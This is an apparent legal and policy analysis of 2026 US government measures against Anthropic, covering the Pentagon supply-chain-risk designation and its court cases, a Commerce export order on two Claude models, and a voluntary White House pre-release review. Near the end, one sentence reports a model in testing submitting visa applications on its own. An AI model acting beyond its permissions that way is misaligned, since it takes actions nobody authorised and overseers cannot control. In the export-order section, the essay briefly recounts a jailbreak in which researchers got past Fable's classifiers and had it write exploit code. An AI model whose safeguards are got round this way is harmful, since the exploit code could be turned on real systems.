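The government had a serious concern about reliability, because a supplier that can decide which military uses are acceptable may fail the armed forces in the middle of a war, even if its intentions are good. Endrias and Rozenshtein accepted this concern even though they thought the designation was unlawful. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement that a commander could reasonably find alarming.

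Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic had been removing restrictions, but a buyer can't be certain that a supplier will continue to do so.

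Michael made a simpler case to CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers make up the Pentagon's supply chain (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The bans he described would be much broader than the two limits in the court record.

Palmer Luckey argues that elected leaders should control the military, and he applies this even to harmless-sounding conditions set by a supplier. Under a ban on targeting innocent civilians, for example, somebody must decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks that law and military policy already answer those questions, and that a company worried about profits and publicity might answer them differently. A missile maker that could cut off supplies whenever it disagreed would have power over foreign policy that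 nobody had voted to give it.

This is a strong argument against letting a supplier supervise military operations. It justifies refusing Anthropic's terms, and Amodei had said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. It is a much weaker justification for punishing a company that declines to sell on other terms. Elected legislators also wrote the procurement statutes, so a secretary who exceeds them is not simply carrying out the voters' wishes.

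The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI complicates its case against Anthropic. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", with restrictions that follow laws and policies the government can change. If so, the Pentagon could fairly treat the two companies differently. But if OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for conditions it accepted from OpenAI.

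### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in San Francisco over § 3252 and in Washington over § 4713. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit and allows 60 days to file them. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic did not receive the formal § 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

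Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked the president's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she found the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay of the injunction.

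On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. The three judges accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they regarded that harm as mainly financial and "relatively contained". They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, and they cited Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. They agreed to hear the case quickly. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Pentagon also rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider.

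In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that motive. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern.

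Lin also found that the official reasons were a pretext. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's executives said in sworn statements that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. They had an interest in saying so, but the government offered no contrary evidence. It dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

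Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the ban. According to Lin's order, the government's lawyer would not say at the hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. That refusal suggests how far the government's position might extend.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government no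 longer claimed that Anthropic could change an installed model, but the majority found it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

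The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. One statute refers to "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which suggests an enemy, while the other refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, who need not have a bad motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other designation. But it also rejected the free-speech claim, which doesn't depend on those definitions. The two courts examined much the same events on retaliation and disagreed about how far to trust the government's explanation.

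The majority's reading seems too broad, because it took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and every software company controls the design of its own product. In its petition for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, Anthropic argued that this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Anthropic benefits from that argument, but it is hard to answer. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't do. Yet the majority also excused shortfalls in the procedure because it thought that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind, and that reasoning weakens the duty to listen for the officials who are most determined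 to act.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

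### What the courts stopped, and the damage meanwhile

Judicial review was the only check that clearly worked, though only partly. Judge Lin blocked the widest measures 27 days after the president announced the ban. By then the safeguards in § 3252 had failed, as officials had skipped the intelligence assessment and the congressional committees had not asked for the missing explanation.

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the nuclear regulator refused a request to use the model. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full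 set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the injunction prevented that estimate from being tested.

Anthropic survived the designation comfortably, listing its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. They closed the first day above the offer price. A smaller developer might have failed within a month if its cloud suppliers were unsure whether they could legally serve it. The dispute may also have made other companies less willing to object. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

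The § 4713 designation has been in force without interruption since March, allowing the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. The ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved.

The government's own conduct makes the alleged danger hard to believe. It said it skipped advance notice because it had to act quickly, yet it gave the military 180 days to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports in the court record say that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. A government would not normally give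 sensitive work to a company it seriously suspected of sabotage.

### The Defense Production Act, from safety reports to a threat

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the president could make companies put military orders first. The Act also lets the government demand information about industry, and President Biden used that authority in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Critics said Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to regulate software.

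President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. Biden had created the reporting duty without a new vote in Congress, so Trump could end it without one. The revocation was an open change of policy within the president's powers, not capture, but it removed the main federal requirement to report on the safety of frontier models.

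Thirteen months later, Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to compel Anthropic to remove its safety limits. The Act plainly lets the government require companies to fill military orders first. It is much less clear that it lets the government rewrite the terms on which a company sells software, and no court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead. Lin treated the threat as evidence of pretext, because treating a product as essential to the military is hard to reconcile with banning it as a danger to the military.

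### Powers that did not come from safety law

None of these powers came from an AI safety law, and the president's ban had no clear statutory basis at all.

Patel and Dean Ball, who both distrust safety regulation, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Patel thinks officials who stretched "supply chain risk" this far would do the same with the vague terms of a safety law. He can also point to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026), which reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

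Supporters of a safety law draw the opposite lesson, that officials did not need such a law to punish a developer. But even a narrow safety law would not have protected Anthropic unless it also restricted the Pentagon's procurement powers.

As written, § 4713 protects a supplier better than § 3252 does, because it provides for notice, a chance to respond and a route to court. Anthropic nevertheless lost under § 4713 and won under § 3252. The urgency exception in § 4713 removed the advance notice, and its broader definition of risk gave the judges who heard the case little reason to overrule the secretary.

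## The June 2026 export control order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

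### A Friday deadline

Anthropic had released both products on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

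*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

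The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

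Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

David Sacks gave the administration's side the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

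Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor, already known, and ones other public models could find. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that if a narrow one justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading company.

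These accounts are partly consistent. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to withdraw the models because he thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawal, so he must have known roughly what worried the officials. But Anthropic still had to infer which report the government was relying on, and it had a few hours to answer.

Anthropic's objection about all new releases is strong if the government's standard was "any jailbreak". An administration official described a narrower standard to Axios, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos. By that standard, a small gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's. This answers the objection only if the gap in Fable's safeguards exposed abilities that weaker models lack, and Anthropic denies that it did.

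### The terms of the lifting

White House officials first told *WIRED* that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues. Security experts said this might be impossible. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

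The government eventually accepted much less than a guarantee. On 26 June Lutnick let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Four days later Lutnick removed the remaining restrictions.

In return, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work beside them, and significant computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. But export control law does not require a developer to give the government computing power, and Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain while its best products were offline. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market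 listing a few weeks earlier.

Lutnick maintained the threat of restrictions, writing on 26 June, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

### How export law reaches a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the detailed rules, which also cover some transfers inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague there, the rules treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export".

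BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

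Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows an "is informed" letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question and it answers, it is hard to decide what Anthropic has exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares three possible targets for an export control.

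| Target | Does export law cover it? | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Probably, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy | Foreign employees who handle the weights; customers never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who could obtain those outputs |
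| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Lutnick chose the broadest target. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

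The government's best reply is that letting people use a model may amount to releasing the technology if rivals can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that, under the existing rules, sharing the runnable version of a program with a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

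The order's geographical reach is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports a concern about hostile intelligence services. But Lutnick used a power tied to particular countries to require licences for Canadians, Britons and everyone else. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter became public. The later analyses, written once the provisions Lutnick cited were known, are more sceptical.

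### Reasons, review and the customer's lawsuit

Lutnick told Anthropic that its models might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He was restating the legal trigger and did not say which foreign users he feared or how they would use the models.

Unlike most agency decisions, export control decisions are exempt under the U.S. Code from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice and comment and on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. The usual "arbitrary and capricious" challenge is therefore unavailable. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

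The exemption does not necessarily bar constitutional claims. A company can also argue that an official acted wholly outside the statute, but that argument rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

Consultation inside the government was weak too. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. The 2018 Act also sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

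The only reported lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose maker of software for lawyers whose developers in Canada used Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on emergency economic sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

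Legion dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court decided whether using a model is an export, so the government can make the same claim again.

### When restricting code restricts speech

A developer challenging a future order might do better with a free-speech claim. The main precedent began in the early 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. The government then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Bernstein challenged those too.

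In May 1999 two of three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. American courts accept such restraints only with strict safeguards, including firm deadlines and prompt judicial review. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on broad national security grounds, set no deadline for deciding some applications, and gave applicants no right to appeal to a court.

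*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. That April another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may sometimes regulate what code does when a computer runs it.

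Restricting code most clearly restricts speech when the government stops someone from publishing it for others to read. Fable's users run the model on Anthropic's servers without reading its code or weights, so *Bernstein* gives little direct protection to their access. The case for protecting Fable's answers is stronger because people read them. A court following *Junger* might still let the government restrict working attack code, but Lutnick's order also covered legal drafting and poetry.

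The procedural part of *Bernstein* fits the order more closely. Lutnick required a licence in advance and set no end date, and the four House members had to ask what criteria he would use to grant one. The government could answer that it never barred Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not identify them.

### Emergency response or selective treatment

Several facts suggest that officials were responding to a security problem. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's best products disappeared, although it also sells competing models. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing the order. They restored Mythos to vetted organisations first and held back Fable, whose safeguards had failed, until Anthropic had a fix. They also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models that month, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions.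 Officials relented after 18 days, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted to punish Anthropic.

The evidence that the flaw was serious is much weaker. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and Anthropic said every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If so, Chinese intelligence could get these particular abilities without Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, so others could check. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

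Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the department assesses models at CAISI. He insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". In S&P Global's account, he did not say what CAISI had concluded before Lutnick signed the letter.

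The history between Anthropic and the administration gives some support to the suspicion of selective treatment. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company three months earlier, and Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that he had been right. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and his reaction is little evidence of Lutnick's reasons. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously instead of being "overly confident". A company's refusal to fix a dangerous flaw is relevant to the risk, but its attitude is not one of the legal conditions for an order.

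The most useful missing fact is whether the jailbreak gave users anything that less capable, unrestricted models would not. The four House members asked for that comparison and for the results of any tests on other companies' models. If the government had such results and they showed a danger unique to the Claude models, the case for an emergency would be strong. There would be a strong case that the government acted selectively if officials knew of an equally serious flaw in a rival's model and did nothing about it.

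To show capture, a critic would need evidence of motive as well as a finding that the flaw was minor, because officials can overreact sincerely. Christakis allows for this in *The Anthropic episode*, suggesting that the order may have been a misguided or disproportionate response. Evidence of motive could include messages between the officials involved. The lawsuit in the Pentagon case made a revealing memo and emails public, but Legion's suit ended before it could do the same for the export order.

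On the public evidence, sincere alarm and a poor process explain the episode better than a plan to punish Anthropic. That is only modestly reassuring, because someone who did have such a plan could have used the same process. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the president's new, nominally voluntary pre-release review process.

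## The White House's voluntary review of new models

The review process that Kessler mentioned has no statutory basis. It grew out of a private disagreement in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 50 companies and organisations, mostly to protect critical infrastructure. When Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, and it complied.

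Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* gives two reasons for the refusal. Officials were worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without slowing down the government's own work. The security worry had some basis. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

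The second reason is a customer's concern about service, which a buyer would normally settle in a contract, and it has little to do with public safety. Since no law required officials to give a formal reason, outsiders can't tell how much each concern counted. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to let important European firms use the model, and wondered whether the White House was punishing the Europeans. The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought this refusal did little harm, but disliked the precedent of the White House vetoing a company's choice of customers.

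### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed an order on the voluntary review of new AI models on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

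Within 60 days, these agencies had to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
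- work with officials to choose those partners.

An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

The trigger for review is narrower than the ones Patel fears. It concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model would not qualify for criticising tariffs. The order limits the government's own examination to 30 days, but it sets no limit on the period that follows, when trusted partners have the model and the public does not.

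Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing these provisions as authority for a licensing system. Many people took it as a promise that the government would not control releases, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its 12 June directive against Anthropic, ten days after the order, without breaching its wording. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the ground that officials had ignored the licensing clause.

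The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June it announced a limited preview instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that the government had requested it. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly 20 government-approved partners would get the most capable version, Sol, and that no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

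OpenAI's own account was more guarded. Its statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". This confirms that officials asked for the limit and knew who the partners were, but not that they approved each customer. Still, a company that has just shown officials its customer list would presumably drop a customer they objected to.

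OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to Mayer Brown. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light", and the public launch followed the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

Anthropic's experience suggests that approval under the voluntary review may give a developer little protection. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued its directive. The source had an interest in saying this, but if the account is right, Anthropic complied with the voluntary system and was not protected by it. A licence holder, by contrast,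 can normally rely on its licence, because the agency needs grounds to revoke it.

### The clearinghouse and the White House's denial

The June order also called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate their search for software flaws and distribute the repairs. The administration launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The order gave the clearinghouse no role in deciding who may use a model.

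CNBC's sources described a much larger role for the White House. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had until then chosen the partners in their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, but one source said they would need explicit government approval for these choices.

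A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that testing and meetings are "voluntary", and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

The review was legally voluntary, since no statute required OpenAI to wait, but it is hard to accept that it was voluntary in practice. OpenAI wanted an open launch, postponed it at the government's request, and said it was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The evidence about Gold Eagle is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources describing plans.

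Joining the system was not entirely voluntary either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* relays a New York Times report that in June the administration pressed Meta, the last large developer that had not agreed to submit its models. Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement soon. The piece also cites Jessica Tillipman's point that the government can impose such terms through its purchasing contracts, which then bind subcontractors too.

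### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration had no plans to publish the document, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

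*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's leaked contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those the public cannot download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the administration rather than a single agency.

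If these reports are accurate, the trigger for review broadened in two months from hacking, the subject of the June order, to "national security risk." That term could also cover biological weapons, an addition many safety researchers would welcome, or a model's refusal to help with surveillance, which is Patel's example. Ball expected this kind of expansion to take years of lobbying and new legislation, but officials could change the definition in a document that Congress had not voted on and the public could not read.

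Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October 2026 that the framework was still unpublished. He asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models the government had approved. The omission would also exclude the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, though Alibaba and DeepSeek were never likely to join a voluntary American process.

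Access to the briefing matters because the companies that attended know rules that their competitors don't. A source told Nolan that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework. This allows for industry capture as well as executive capture, since large developers can influence the terms while smaller ones hear about them from reporters.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the informal system did not prevent all foreign testing that summer. It is not known whether the August framework prevents it. A ban on foreign testing would have a security rationale, because each extra copy or login has to be protected, but it would also let Washington decide which allies could prepare their defences.

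Another reported term would limit access to a model by "employees" during the review. Nolan thinks this may mean the developer's staff. It could also mean government employees, since the June order asked for protection against insiders. On Nolan's reading, officials would gain a say over how a company uses its own model internally. Some safety researchers have long wanted somebody to oversee such use.

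In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the document so that Congress could consult it while writing legislation. Several senators had also asked for information. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight should belong to a civilian agency that people could see and question. The White House had still not published the document when Conner wrote.

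### The Joint Commitment and Emil Michael's warning

The framework stayed private, but the White House obtained public promises from AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* calls what appears to be the same agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the repairs.

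These are sensible promises, and they leave much of the judgement to people outside the government. But the accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, and President Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds a fault and the company disputes it, nobody has said which official, if any, decides whether the company has broken its promises.

Two weeks later, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force was responding to an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate correction or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*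 (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the force and is building its system for reporting incidents. The day after the meeting, he gave an interview that The Information reported in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, and that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example, he said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI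 labs in line*).

Cooperation is not one of the legal conditions for an export order, so an official who treats the power as a way to make companies cooperate is describing a different test from the one Congress wrote. Michael may, however, have meant only that the government would act quickly in a real emergency, since he said that the president would act "with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

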